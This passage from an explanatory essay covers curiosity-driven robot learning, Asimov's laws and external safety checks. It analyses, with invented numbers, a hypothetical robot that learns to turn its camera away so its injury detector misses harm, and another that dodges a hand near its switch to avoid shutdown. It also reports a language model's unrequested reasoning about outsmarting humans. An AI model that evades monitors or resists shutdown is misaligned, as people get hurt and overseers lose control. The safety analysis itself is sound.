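Another group of researchers removed the values altogether. They used a principle called homeokinesis, which Der and Martius (2016), in *Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots*, trace back about two decades. The name plays on homeostasis, in which a system acts to keep its internal variables near a preferred value. A homeokinetic robot has no such preferred value. Its controller keeps adjusting itself so that the robot's movement is both sensitive and predictable. Movement is sensitive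 when a small change in what the robot senses or does noticeably changes what it senses next.

Neither predictability nor sensitivity is enough alone. Le Goff, Smith and Hart (2026) explain in *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* that a robot that maximised only predictability would stay still, while one that maximised only sensitivity would move chaotically.

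Smith, Dharmadi and colleagues (2019), in *Deep recurrent neural networks for self-organising robot control*, set out the learning rule. The controller turns the current sensor readings into motor commands, and an internal model predicts the next readings. The model adapts to reduce its prediction error, ξ. If the controller did the same, the robot might just stop, since stillness is easy to predict. The controller therefore reduces what is called the time-loop error, which is how different the previous reading would have had to be for the prediction to come out right. For a robot with one sensor, this is approximately

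η = ξ / J

where J is the sensitivity, or how much the next reading changes when the present one changes slightly. After every step, each parameter c of the controller shifts a little in the direction that makes η² smaller:

c ← c − ε × (slope of η² with respect to c)

where ε is the learning rate. With several sensors J becomes a matrix, and the controller uses its inverse. Some invented numbers show why this gets a robot moving:

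| What the robot is doing | Prediction error ξ | Sensitivity J | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing almost still | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0400 |
| Moving smoothly | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.0025 |
| Thrashing about | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.0900 |

The robot predicts best when it is almost still, but its time-loop error is lowest when it moves smoothly.

*A Sensor-Based Learning Algorithm for the Self-Organization of Robot Behavior* (2009) applies this rule to a simulated snake made of ten heavy spheres. Only the head has a motor, and it is too weak to drag the tail in an arbitrary direction. The controller senses only the head's velocity. For the first 18,000 steps, or about three minutes of simulated time, the head twitches and the tail sometimes swings. The controller gradually becomes more sensitive and starts to amplify the swinging, which also makes the movement easier to predict. Then the whole snake begins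 to rotate about its centre, with the spheres spinning so fast that it stays rigid. When it hits a wall, the rotation slows and then picks up again.

Nobody had programmed rotation, and it would probably have been hard to predict from the learning rule. The controller doesn't retain the movement either, because its parameters change about as fast as the behaviour does. A designer who wants to keep a useful movement has to store the settings separately.

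Homeokinetic robots can cover a lot of ground. Smith and colleagues stacked several homeokinetic controllers and ran a simulated four-wheeled robot on hilly terrain for 20 minutes. On the easier terrain, it visited 84 per cent of the area with one layer and 94 per cent with five, but only 80 per cent with seven. Le Goff and colleagues used a single controller to test quickly whether a newly generated robot body could move. In 20 minutes, the best bodies visited around half of a flat simulated arena four metres across, and less than a fifth of one with cracks in the floor. On the flat floor, they often dragged themselves along the walls or got stuck against them. This was good enough for comparing bodies, but the robots were not looking for anything as they moved.

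Later versions changed the quantity that the controller optimises. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, used predictive information, which measures how much the past of the sensor readings reveals about their future. In its one-step form it is

predictive information = H(next reading) − H(next reading, given the present one)

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty. A motionless robot always gets the same reading, so both terms are 0. A robot that jumps at random among eight readings has 3 bits of uncertainty in both terms, and the difference is again 0. If it cycles through the eight readings in a fixed order, the first term is 3 bits and the second is 0. The measure therefore favours varied behaviour with predictable consequences, much as homeokinesis does.

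*A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence* (Der and Martius, 2015) replaced the optimisation with a simpler rule that strengthens connections between things that change together. The researchers dropped a simulated humanoid with 18 motors onto the floor, where it landed face down. Small movements grew, its hips began to sway, and after a long series of other patterns it crawled forward. When its arms were weaker, it crawled lower. The rule had no term for crawling. The direction came mostly from the shape of the body, because having its lower legs on the floor made it harder to move backwards.

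A six-legged robot whose front and back were nearly identical mostly swayed or jumped on the spot. To get it to walk, Der and Martius adjusted its internal model by hand to encourage certain relations between the legs. In one version, four negative entries were enough to make neighbouring legs on each side move in opposite phase, and the robot began to walk within seconds. A designer can therefore steer such a robot with very little intervention, but has to know which relations between the joints will produce the desired movement.

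The rule has also worked on a physical robot arm with artificial muscles and tendons. In *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots*, Der and Martius (2017) attached different objects to the arm without giving its controller any information about what they were. The arm shook a half-filled bottle along the bottle's axis, turned a wheel, and wiped a table with a brush. The designers had set three main parameters, which govern the size of the movements, their preferred frequency, and how far back the controller's memory reaches. The attached object determined most of the rest of the behavior. The rule has no term for spilling, so the arm might well shake an open cup of tea too.

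### Novelty, surprise and competence

A curious robot needs a more specific reward than just being active. The rewards usually proposed lead to quite different behavior, for example in a robot that has just discovered a kitchen drawer.

A novelty reward favors states the robot has seldom encountered. In a simple version, the reward on the Nth visit is 1/√N, so opening a drawer earns 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth, and the robot soon moves on to the cupboard. A surprise reward depends on prediction error, so opening the drawer is rewarded only as long as the contents differ from what the robot expected. With a competence reward, the robot sets itself a goal, such as opening the drawer without jamming it, and is rewarded for improving. It may open the same drawer two hundred times in an afternoon, which a novelty-seeking robot would have little reason to do.

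Rewarding a robot for surprise, or prediction error, draws it toward things it doesn't know, including some it can't learn. Suppose a faulty lamp in the hall flickers at random, and the robot tries to predict whether it will be on or off. It will be wrong half the time however long it watches, so it will keep earning rewards and could stay there indefinitely. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static. Novelty rewards can cause the same problem if the robot treats every new pattern of static as a new state.

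A widely used remedy is to reward learning progress, the rate at which the errors shrink. Martius and colleagues credit the pioneering work on this to Jürgen Schmidhuber. One way to measure it is

learning progress = average error over an earlier period − average error over the latest period

with both averages taken within the same activity. The figures below are invented. They give the share of wrong predictions in successive blocks of 100 attempts.

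| Activity | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Watching the flickering lamp | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pushing a ball | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

A robot rewarded for raw error always prefers the lamp, because the lamp's error of 0.50 is the highest in every column. A robot rewarded for progress gets 0 from both the lamp and the wall. It gets 0.12 from the ball after the second block, then 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04. As the ball becomes predictable, the reward shrinks and the robot looks for something else.

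A real robot's results would be less tidy than the table, because the share of wrong guesses about a random lamp varies by chance. With blocks of 100 guesses, the difference between two blocks will typically be about 0.07. With blocks of 10 it will be about 0.22, which is more than any reward the robot gets from the ball. The designer therefore has to choose how long a period the robot uses to judge its progress. If the period is short, the robot can still be drawn to noise, and if it is long, the robot is slow to notice that it has started learning something.

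The robot also has to compare its errors within a single activity. If it compared its latest errors with those from whatever it was doing before, it could watch the lamp, turn to the blank wall, and record a large improvement. It would then have a reason to keep alternating between the two without learning anything.

### The Playground Experiment

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, built a robot that works out for itself what counts as one activity. It stores each experience as a situation, an action and a result. When it has collected enough examples, it splits them into two groups so that the results within each group are as similar as possible, and it keeps splitting as more examples come in. Each group has its own predictor and record of errors. To choose an action, the robot compares several candidates and usually picks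 the one whose group has the highest learning progress. The rest of the time it acts at random, so that it can discover when a neglected activity has become learnable.

They first tested this on a simulated robot that could drive around and make sounds. Depending on the pitch, a toy moved at random, stayed still, or jumped to the robot. The robot first concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump, after which the toy was always the same distance away. It then moved on to the pitches that kept the toy still, where the distance depended on its own driving. It largely ignored the pitches that made the toy move at random, even though its errors there were the largest.

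The Playground Experiment put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with a toy it could bite and a hanging toy it could hit. The robot could turn its head, swing a front leg, and crouch to bite, and could vary the direction or strength of these movements. Simple sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether the robot had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had no information about which movement suited which toy.

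The AIBO first moved more or less at random and mostly missed the toys. Then it went through periods of concentrating on one kind of movement, such as biting, in all directions and whether or not there was anything to bite. Later, it directed its bites mainly at the toy it could bite and its blows mainly at the one it could hit. This general progression was fairly regular, but the order in which the robot took up the individual movements, and how long it spent on each, differed between runs.

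This is a better result than a high score on a task, because nobody programmed the stages, which look a bit like an infant's. But the setting was very favourable. The designers had reduced biting to a single command with a few settings, and the visual scene to a few signals. They had also chosen toys that responded to the robot's actions in different, learnable ways. A house contains many more things to make progress on and, unlike the play mat, people who might object to being bitten.

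### Language models that set their own tasks

Researchers have since applied learning progress to agents built on language models. These agents' goals are sentences, and there may be too many to practise each one and measure the improvement. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in a text-based world with a large set of goals written by people, some of them impossible. The agent learned to estimate its chance of success from the wording of a goal, so practice on one goal also improved its estimates for similar ones. It then favoured the goals on which it expected to improve most. In their comparison, only this method let the agent master the whole set of goals as the set changed.

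*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also lets the model write the tasks. A single language model writes programming problems and tries to solve them, while a separate program runs the code to check the answers. The model gets no reward for writing a problem if its attempts to solve it all succeed or all fail. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a problem it solves one time in four gives a reward of 0.75. The model improved at coding and mathematics without any problems written by people.

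This reward measures current difficulty, not progress, so unpredictable outcomes could keep earning it, as in the flickering lamp example. A problem whose answer depended on a coin flip would be solved about half the time and would earn a reward of about 0.5 forever. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by rejecting programs that do not give the same output every time.

The researchers also flagged a safety concern. While writing a task, one version trained from the model Llama-3.1-8B produced a passage of reasoning with an aim nobody had asked for, which was to outsmart other machines and less intelligent humans. The passage may have only echoed science fiction in the original training data, and a single passage is weak evidence that the model had acquired such a goal. But it does show that checking the answers to self-made tasks doesn't check the tasks themselves.

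### Knowing the drive but not the behaviour

A designer can predict some things from a drive alone. Ernest will learn to avoid bumps that earn it nothing, a homeokinetic robot will not stand still for long if its body allows it to move, and a robot rewarded for learning progress will eventually lose interest in a flickering lamp. But the designer cannot predict from the drive which cycle Ernest will settle into, that the snake will spin, or whether the AIBO will start biting before it starts hitting.

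Randomness is only part of the reason. Der and Martius point out that their rule and their simulated physics contain no randomness, yet the humanoid's behaviour still depends on how it is first pushed, on the settings and on its contact with the floor. Predicting what it will do more or less requires running the simulation. No simulation would be accurate enough to predict what a real robot would do in a real house.

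Watching a robot helps predict its behaviour more for some designs than for others. Ernest becomes easy to predict once it has settled into a cycle, at least until its surroundings change. A robot that seeks learning progress tends to abandon activities it has mastered, which may be just when the people around it have got used to them, so what it did last month is a poor guide to what it will do next month. Someone could freeze its learning after a successful trial and copy the result to other robots, but the copies would no longer adapt to their households, which was the main reason for building them this way.

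The designer has firmer control over what the robot can physically do. An AIBO without a working jaw cannot learn to bite, and a motor with a low maximum force limits the damage from any habit the robot acquires. These limits hold whatever the robot becomes interested in, but they also restrict what it can learn and how much it can help.

The designer of a curious robot in the old man's house would know that the robot will look for things whose behaviour it is getting better at predicting. A pill bottle would probably be one of them, because it rattles, rolls and comes apart, but the formula for learning progress contains nothing about pills.

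## Can an ethical rule be built into a robot that learns its own concepts?

One way to protect the pill bottle, and the man who needs it, would be to give the curious robot a rule as well as its drives. Lee McCauley, who designed the neural schema mechanism, had learned from Asimov's essays that Asimov expected real robots to follow the Three Laws. Asimov saw them as a plain statement of the safety measures in any human tool. McCauley therefore e-mailed a handful of robotics and AI researchers, whom he had met or knew only from their papers, and asked how feasible it would be to embed the laws so deeply in future robots that a robot could not break them.

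Almost everyone replied, and McCauley posted five of the answers on the University of Memphis web page *The 3 Laws of Robotics*. In papers about the exchange published in 2007, he called the responses unscientific but thought they made clear why the laws were impractical in general. Answers from five people he had picked himself can't show what the field believed, but their arguments can be tested without a larger sample.

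### The five replies

David Bourne, of Carnegie Mellon University, was mainly concerned that a robot can follow an instruction without knowing whether it will drive the robot through a human being. He thought the robot should check by some independent means, such as looking for a person before it swings its arm. But looking can miss the danger, and it is also an action, with consequences that the robot would have to check in turn. Bourne also disliked the Third Law, because it puts self-protection below obedience. People make so many programming mistakes that most robots already reject commands to move faster or push harder than their design allows, and he thought they should.

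Doug Blank, of Bryn Mawr College, was one of the researchers who had wanted to bring up a robot with no assigned task. He replied that most robots could not recognise that something was a person, and that this was the easiest concept in the laws. They would also need concepts of harm, intention and self, and would have to predict the results of their actions. A robot capable of all this would probably not run on readable rules. Its behaviour would emerge from many lower-level systems, so it would follow spoken rules about as well as people do. Nobody would know how to write the rules into its hardware, a task he compared to performing brain surgery to stop someone from breaking the law.

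Maja Mataric, of the University of Southern California, pointed out that robotics textbooks did not mention the laws. The software that keeps a robot safe is complex and spread across its control system, and short, independent rules can interfere with one another. She added that the aims behind the laws were still a priority for any robot that interacts with people.

James Kuffner, also at Carnegie Mellon, objected that computers deal with logical and numerical problems, and he did not see how to encode "come to harm" as either.

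Aaron Sloman, of the University of Birmingham, also thought the laws were vague and contradictory, but he raised the more basic question of whether anyone should implement them. He thought doing so would be unethical in some cases.

### Recognising people and harm

Blank and Kuffner both say that the robot lacks the necessary concepts, but Blank mostly means perception and Kuffner means definition. A robot with perfect eyesight would still need to know what counts as harm. Sloman gives the example of a parent who forcibly stops a child from doing something dangerous. This is good parenting, but the same act by a stranger might count as harm. Clarke found similar problems in Asimov's stories. In one, a mind-reading robot takes the First Law to cover hurt feelings, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* describes another story,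 in which the robots count only one group of people as human and can therefore commit genocide while obeying the laws.

Machine perception has improved a great deal since 2007. By 2026, vision-language models, neural networks trained on images and text, could pick out people in ordinary scenes and name many hazards, such as a pan handle sticking out over the edge of a stove. The roboticist Daniel Wilson, quoted by Brookings, had complained that Asimov's laws are in English and asked, "How the heck do you program that?" An engineer can now type them into a prompt. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) both include Asimov's laws among their "constitutions", or written rules for robots. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) gives a language model the laws, a question and an answer, and has it label the answer "ethical", "neutral" or "non-ethical".

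This also partly answers Kuffner. A language model doesn't need a definition of harm, because it has learned how people use the word. But people disagree about cases like the restrained child, and the model would at least need information about the robot's relationship to the child. A label of "neutral", which in *Emergent Alignment* covers ambiguous answers, would not settle whether the robot should move its arm.

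Another problem is that a robot that learns its own concepts bases them on what its body can do, so its concept of the old man might amount to "the thing that lifts me onto the mat". A vision-language model could supply the human concept of a person as an extra signal, much as a bumper signals contact. The robot would then have a reliable signal for "person", but it would still need a motive to act on it.

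### Predicting what an action will do

A rule against causing harm requires the robot to know the results of an action before it acts. Bourne is right that no amount of checking can make the robot certain of those results, but surgeons and drivers also have to stop checking and act without certainty. How well the rule works in practice depends on how good the robot's predictions are when it acts.

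*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes how Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed a humanoid robot to check its actions against Asimov's Three Laws in simple settings. One layer of the robot's software set a goal, such as delivering a package, a second turned the goal into tasks, such as picking up an object, and a third turned the tasks into movements. The robot evaluated whether the results of its actions would violate any of the laws, and the researchers deliberately gave it goals that conflicted with them. But someone first had to decide which states of the world counted as violations.

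A schema network learns its predictions from experience, so they are least reliable where the robot has least experience. Errors also accumulate over several steps, and in Lagriffoul's simulation they cancelled out the benefit of looking three steps ahead. Many household accidents take at least three steps. For example, the robot moves a stool, the man gets up in the dark, and he trips over it. A vision-language model might recognise the stool as a hazard once it was in the way, but it would be less help in predicting whether this robot's arm, with its worn elbow joint, was about to spill a full cup of tea.

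The robot must also predict what will happen if it does nothing. Clarke describes a scene from Asimov in which a tractor is about to hit a little girl, and the robot Robbie snatches her up so fast that he knocks the breath out of her. A rule based only on the effect of Robbie's grip would have prevented the rescue. Clarke concludes that in many situations every action carries some risk to someone, so a useful robot has to judge how much risk is tolerable.

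### Rules that conflict

The story that introduced the Three Laws is about a conflict between them. The robot Speedy has orders to fetch selenium, but a dangerous gas is in the way. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* explains that Speedy retreats from the gas until the threat recedes, then starts following the order again, and so goes round in circles. The humans end the deadlock by putting themselves in danger, which triggers the First Law. Under a strict ranking of the laws, Speedy would have gone into the gas, because obedience outranks self-protection. In the story, the laws act more like forces of varying strength, and Speedy circles where they balance.

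A strict ranking of the laws would have got Speedy moving, but it can't settle conflicts within a single law. Sloman notes that preventing harm to one person can harm another, and that something may be good for a person now and bad for the same person later. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, asked when an agent should prevent a human from harming herself, which is roughly the case of the man who refuses his pills. Orders can conflict too, and Clarke quotes a story in which someone asks whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal, or a decent person who does not understand the consequences of the order. In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law" that put humanity above any individual. A robot following it would have to weigh harm to one person against harm to humanity, and harm to humanity is even harder to detect.

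Software can apply such a ranking when it has only a few options. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a supervising program used Asimov's laws to rank two or three possible tasks, and the researchers could verify whether such a program chose the least bad one. They used the laws as a test case "despite their obvious shortcomings". But the tasks came with annotations showing which were preferable to others, and working that out is the hard part for a robot in a house.

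Better perception does not remove these conflicts. A robot that can see that the man is ill and doesn't want his pills still has to decide what to do. The objection is weaker against a narrow prohibition, such as a limit on how hard the robot may press against anyone. That rule seldom conflicts with anything in ordinary housework, although it might have stopped Robbie.

### Finding the part to change

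Blank's comparison with brain surgery fits a large neural network, whose knowledge is spread over millions of connections. It fits a schema network less well, because an engineer can read the schemas and find every one that mentions the man.

Changing what the network has learned is harder. Suppose the engineer finds that "man nearby" has a value of −0.3, because a man often stands between the robot and its lamp, and changes the value to +0.5. The network calculates this value from what the robot can achieve with and without the man nearby. It will keep doing so after the change, and the value will drift back towards −0.3.

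The designer fixes the sensors and the primitive goals in advance, and only these do not drift. A lasting rule would therefore have to be built into them.

### A prohibition as a primitive goal

McCauley didn't mention his schema mechanism in the e-mail or in his comments on the replies, but the mechanism has an obvious place for a prohibition. An example with invented numbers can show how well the prohibition would work.

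The designer adds an item called "person hurt" and wires it to a detector, so the robot does not have to learn the concept. The item gets its own primitive goal node with a desirability of −1. This goal stays at full strength all the time, unlike the charging goal, which matters less when the battery is full.

A built-in goal of not hurting people has no effect at first, because the network learns what an action does by observing the results, and "person hurt" has never switched on. The robot would have to hurt someone, probably several times, before it had enough evidence to form a schema. To avoid this, the designer can supply some schemas in advance or attach the goal to a milder signal, such as any contact between the bumper and a person, so that the robot can learn from touching someone's ankle without injuring them.

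Once the robot has learned that an action can cause harm, the prohibition extends to that action. Suppose driving forward when a foot is ahead hurts the man 4 times out of 10. The schema for this gets a desirability of −1 × 0.4 = −0.4, and the weight on its link falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. The robot might learn in the same way not to pull a rug he is standing on, even if nobody thought to write a rule about rugs. This is an advantage over a set of written prohibitions.

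Unfortunately, the network chooses among schemas, not movements. If the lamp and the man's foot are both ahead, the robot can also use its schema for driving forward to the charging mat. That schema still has a desirability of 0.9 and a link weight of 0.95, because its expected result is charging, so the network chooses it and the robot drives over the foot. The prohibition has only discouraged driving forward for the sake of hurting him. The network could learn a more specific schema that covers both the lamp and the foot, but little would prompt this learning if the robot reaches the mat either way.

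The designer could fix this by making the robot add up the values of everything a movement is likely to cause, and by increasing the penalty for hurting someone. With the current penalty, driving forward would be worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which is positive, so the robot would still go. With a penalty of P, and a trip otherwise worth 0.9, the robot will go whenever it estimates the risk of hurting someone at less than 0.9/P.

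| Penalty P | Highest risk accepted per trip | Average time between injuries at that risk, with three trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 hours |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4 days |
| 100 | 0.009 | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 1 year |

The penalty never becomes an absolute prohibition. The robot weighs it against the benefit of acting, so the designer has to choose the tolerable risk that Clarke wrote about. A very high penalty can stop the robot from helping. With a penalty of 1,000, it would refuse to take a phone to a man who had fallen if it detected a one-in-a-thousand chance of bumping him, assuming that fetching the phone was also worth 0.9.

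The robot also has to estimate these small risks from experience. If the true risk of injury is 0.0009 per trip, the robot will most likely complete 200 trips without hurting anyone. It will then estimate the risk as zero, so the expected penalty will be zero however large the penalty is. Unless the designer supplies an estimate in advance, the larger penalties in the table will only affect the robot's choices after the first injury.

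### Depending on a detector

All of this assumes that "person hurt" switches on when a person is hurt. A pressure sensor will not detect a burn, and a microphone used to detect cries will miss an injured person who stays silent. A vision-language model would recognise far more injuries than either, but only those visible to the camera.

Delayed harm is a problem even with a perfect detector, because the network links each change to the schema that has just run. If the robot gives the man a second dose of medicine at noon and he collapses at three, the network will link the collapse to whatever the robot was doing then. Harm through inaction is also difficult. When the man falls without the robot's involvement, "person hurt" switches on equally often whatever the robot has just done, so the network doesn't learn how to prevent falls.

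A more serious problem is that the robot may learn to avoid the detector. Suppose that the detector uses the robot's own camera, that the penalty is 10, and that the robot hurts the man on 5 out of every 100 trips past his chair. The trip is worth 0.9 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.4. With the camera turned away, the detector misses four injuries out of five, so the robot registers only 1 injury in 100 trips, and the trip appears to be worth 0.9 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.8. If these are the best options in each case, the learned goal "camera turned away" has a value of

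0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

This is positive, so the robot comes to seek it. It learns to look away before it drives past the man's chair. He gets hurt at least as often as before, and probably more often because the robot can't see him. An engineer reading the schemas would find only a camera movement that the robot seemed to favor for no obvious reason, and nothing about hurting or deceiving anyone.

The designer could add a penalty for turning the camera away, but the robot might learn to approach the man from behind a table, or to close the door first. A ceiling camera would be harder to avoid, though the robot could still affect what the camera records. The prohibition applies to a signal, and the robot can learn to change that signal without changing what happens to the man. A check outside the learning system could stop the motors regardless of what motives the robot had acquired.

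In McCauley's network, strongly unwanted states attract as much attention as wanted ones. If "person hurt" carries a large penalty, the network may well broadcast it and boost the schemas that lead to injury. The designer would have to make sure that the negative desirability always outweighed this boost.

The prohibition is easy to find and correct because it is a single number on a labelled node, but this also makes it easy to abuse. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argue that building ethical robots inevitably makes it easier to build unethical ones, and they report three experiments in which they easily modified an ethical robot to behave unethically. In the schema network, changing −10 to +10 would be enough to make the robot use what it had learned about avoiding injuries to cause them.

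### Whether such laws would be wrong

Sloman's moral objection would apply even if all of this worked. He called the Three Laws a form of racialism or speciesism. If a robot is as intelligent as a person, has been around as long, and has as many friends and dependents, he sees no reason why its ethical laws should differ from ours.

Sloman's argument applies much more to some of the laws than to others. We already expect people not to injure one another, so a robot with the same duty would not be at a disadvantage. The Second Law, which requires robots to obey humans, is harder to defend. Clarke says it makes robots slaves to humans and appears to require a robot to take itself apart on command. Someone who accepts Sloman's argument could keep the ban on injuring people and drop the duty to obey.

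Sloman's conditions also exclude every robot described so far. He preferred education to special laws for robots with humanlike intelligence, but he thought designers of other robots had the same responsibilities as designers of nuclear power plants or giant dams. Still, a robot that grows up in a household for many years and forms its own concepts is closer to what he had in mind than a factory arm. His objection would become harder to dismiss if developmental robotics succeeded completely.

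### Duties for the people who build robots

McCauley thought public fear would be the biggest hurdle for intelligent robots. Asimov had called it the Frankenstein complex, the fear of technologies that seem to intrude on God's domain. McCauley argued that the fear was unfounded and that robots would not rebel. In his reply, Sloman thought intelligent machines were very unlikely to treat people worse than people already treat one another, though he did not discuss rebellion. He wrote that the more intelligent machines are, the less likely they are to act out of religious intolerance, nationalism, greed or sadism.

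A schema network partly supports Sloman's reasoning. A robot with drives to charge its battery and avoid collisions has no obvious source of greed or hatred. But even without these, or any ambition to rule the world, it can learn to dodge a person's hand near its switch just to keep its battery charged.

McCauley considered Asimov's laws impractical, so he wanted roboticists to preserve the laws' spirit by holding themselves to a standard similar to the Hippocratic oath. In a way, this deals with Kuffner's question about how to encode "harm", because it leaves interpreting the word to people, who already have the concept.

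Others have made similar proposals since. Gams (2025) finds existing codes too vague, so his proposal in *The Oath of Researchers and Developers* includes concrete examples of ethical dilemmas. Siafakas, in *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?*, argues that scientists' personal responsibility could help keep AI beneficial. *The Heart and the Chip*, in IEEE Spectrum, says an oath need not be a condition of entering the profession, but that roboticists should seriously consider making it standard practice.

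The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that critics call the idea of an oath too simplistic. *Robot ethics and bad workmen* makes the sharper objection that the people who comply with an ethical code are not the ones anyone needs to worry about. This is convincing for people who want to build dangerous robots, but less so for a household robot, where harm is more likely to come from a well-meaning engineer with a deadline. An oath might give that engineer a reason to delay the release, but it would not reveal that the robot had learned to look away from the man's chair.

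Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University proposed three alternative laws with more specific duties (*Want Responsible Robotics?*, Ohio State University, 2009). Under the first, people may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. The third gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and this doesn't conflict with the first two laws. For example, Woods says a robot should not drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to.

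Murphy and Woods object that Asimov made the robot responsible for safety, whereas the law treats it as a product and holds its owner or manufacturer liable. They want robots to carry recorders like the black boxes in aircraft, so that investigators can trace what a robot was doing when something went wrong. They add that engineers have known since the 1960s how to stop a robot from making dangerous moves while a person is driving it. Many robots still lacked this protection in 2009, mainly, they say, because of the cost of the extra sensors.

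Some of these duties are difficult to apply to a robot that keeps learning. A robot could meet every standard on the day of its deployment and learn to avoid its injury detector three months later, so the first law would have to require either repeated testing or that the robot stop learning once it had passed. The second law would help with conflicting orders, because the robot could treat the old man, his nurse and a visiting child differently. But the robot would have to recognise their roles, so part of the problem with concepts would remain. The third law addresses the robot that dodges the hand near its switch. A designer would have to build in the smooth handover before the robot could learn to prevent it.

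Murphy and Woods do not accept unpredictability as an excuse. Designers may not know which disturbances a robot will meet, but they know it will meet some and should design for them. By that standard, the company that put the robot in the old man's house would be accountable for the robot's habit of looking away, even though nobody programmed that habit.

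## Can rules be enforced from outside the learning system?

The robot learned to look away from the man's chair because the prohibition was one more value in the learning network. Engineers can instead leave the learning system alone and put a separate component between it and the motors. The robot still forms whatever goals its experience leads it to, but its actions have to pass a check that its experience can't alter.

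Alan Winfield calls his version of this component a consequence engine. In Robohub's *ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges*, he describes a loop that would work like this in the old man's house:

1. The robot generates its possible next actions, such as driving forward to the mat, turning, or staying where it is.
2. The engine simulates each action in an internal model of the robot and the room. In the simulation, driving forward ends with a wheel on the man's foot.
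3. A set of rules rates each predicted outcome, and contact with a foot counts as unsafe.
4. The engine blocks driving forward, and the robot chooses among the remaining actions in its usual way.

Winfield stresses in another Robohub article that the engine only rules out actions and does not control the robot. The robot would work normally with the engine switched off. An engineer can therefore read, test and change the rule without touching anything the robot has learned, which avoids the brain surgery that Doug Blank thought built-in laws would require. The rule also stays as the engineer set it, whereas a corrected value in a schema network would drift back.

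### A robot, a hole and a stand-in for a person

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, tested the idea on physical robots. They first imagined a robot and a person near a hole in the ground and rated the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
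| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot that considered only its own safety would stand still or go left, and the person would fall in. Winfield and colleagues added a second rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person, which here means going right and bumping into her before she reaches the hole. The rule can require actions as well as veto them, so it covers harm through inaction, which a schema network has trouble learning about. But it also lets the robot collide with someone based on a prediction.

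In the experiment, small wheeled robots called e-pucks drove around an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the person. It drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles, but it could not detect the hole. Twice a second, a simulator on a nearby laptop predicted the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves by A.

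On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and got in the way, so H's obstacle avoidance turned it aside. This worked in all the runs Winfield and colleagues report. They then sent two robots towards the hole at once. In 33 runs, A saved at least one about 58 per cent of the time and both 9 per cent of the time. In roughly 14 runs it saved neither. In the run they describe in detail, the engine favoured neither robot, so A tried to rescue both and reached them too late. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, calls this "dithering".

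The successful rescues depended on small, chance differences in where and when the robots started, which sometimes led the engine to detect one danger before the other. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they thought ethicists should have a say in whom a robot saves. That seems right for the choice of person, but the dithering looks like an engineering fault, since even tossing a coin and sticking to the result would be better than saving nobody. The engine starts afresh every half second, with no memory of its previous choice. Letting predictions build up before acting, as Lagriffoul's simulated robot did, would probably have helped.

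The conditions were also easier than those in a house. An overhead tracking system gave A the position of everything around it, the programmers had entered the hole in A's model beforehand, and H's movements were very easy to predict. The trials show that a physical robot can check its actions quickly enough to be useful. But A learned nothing during them, so they don't show that such a check can contain a robot whose skills and goals keep changing.

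In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield accepts the modest description that his team's robot takes into account one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions. He and his colleagues do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. A forecast of where people will be standing in ten seconds cannot represent a promise or a patient's right to refuse medication.

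### Changing one line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield's warning that ethical robots make unethical ones easier to build was based on a later version of the same design. They used two 60-centimetre-tall Nao humanoids in a guessing game. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, and only one was correct. One Nao played the person and picked a button without knowing which was right. The other knew the answer and could walk to either button, point to either one, or do nothing.

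About once a second, the second robot predicted where both of them would end up after each option, on the assumption that the person would go wherever it pointed. It then scored each final position by its distance d from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A person standing on the wrong button scored about 0.08, and a person a metre away from it scored almost 1. The ethical robot ranked its options by the person's score. When she headed for the wrong button, it waved its arms and pointed to the right one. Otherwise, it left her alone.

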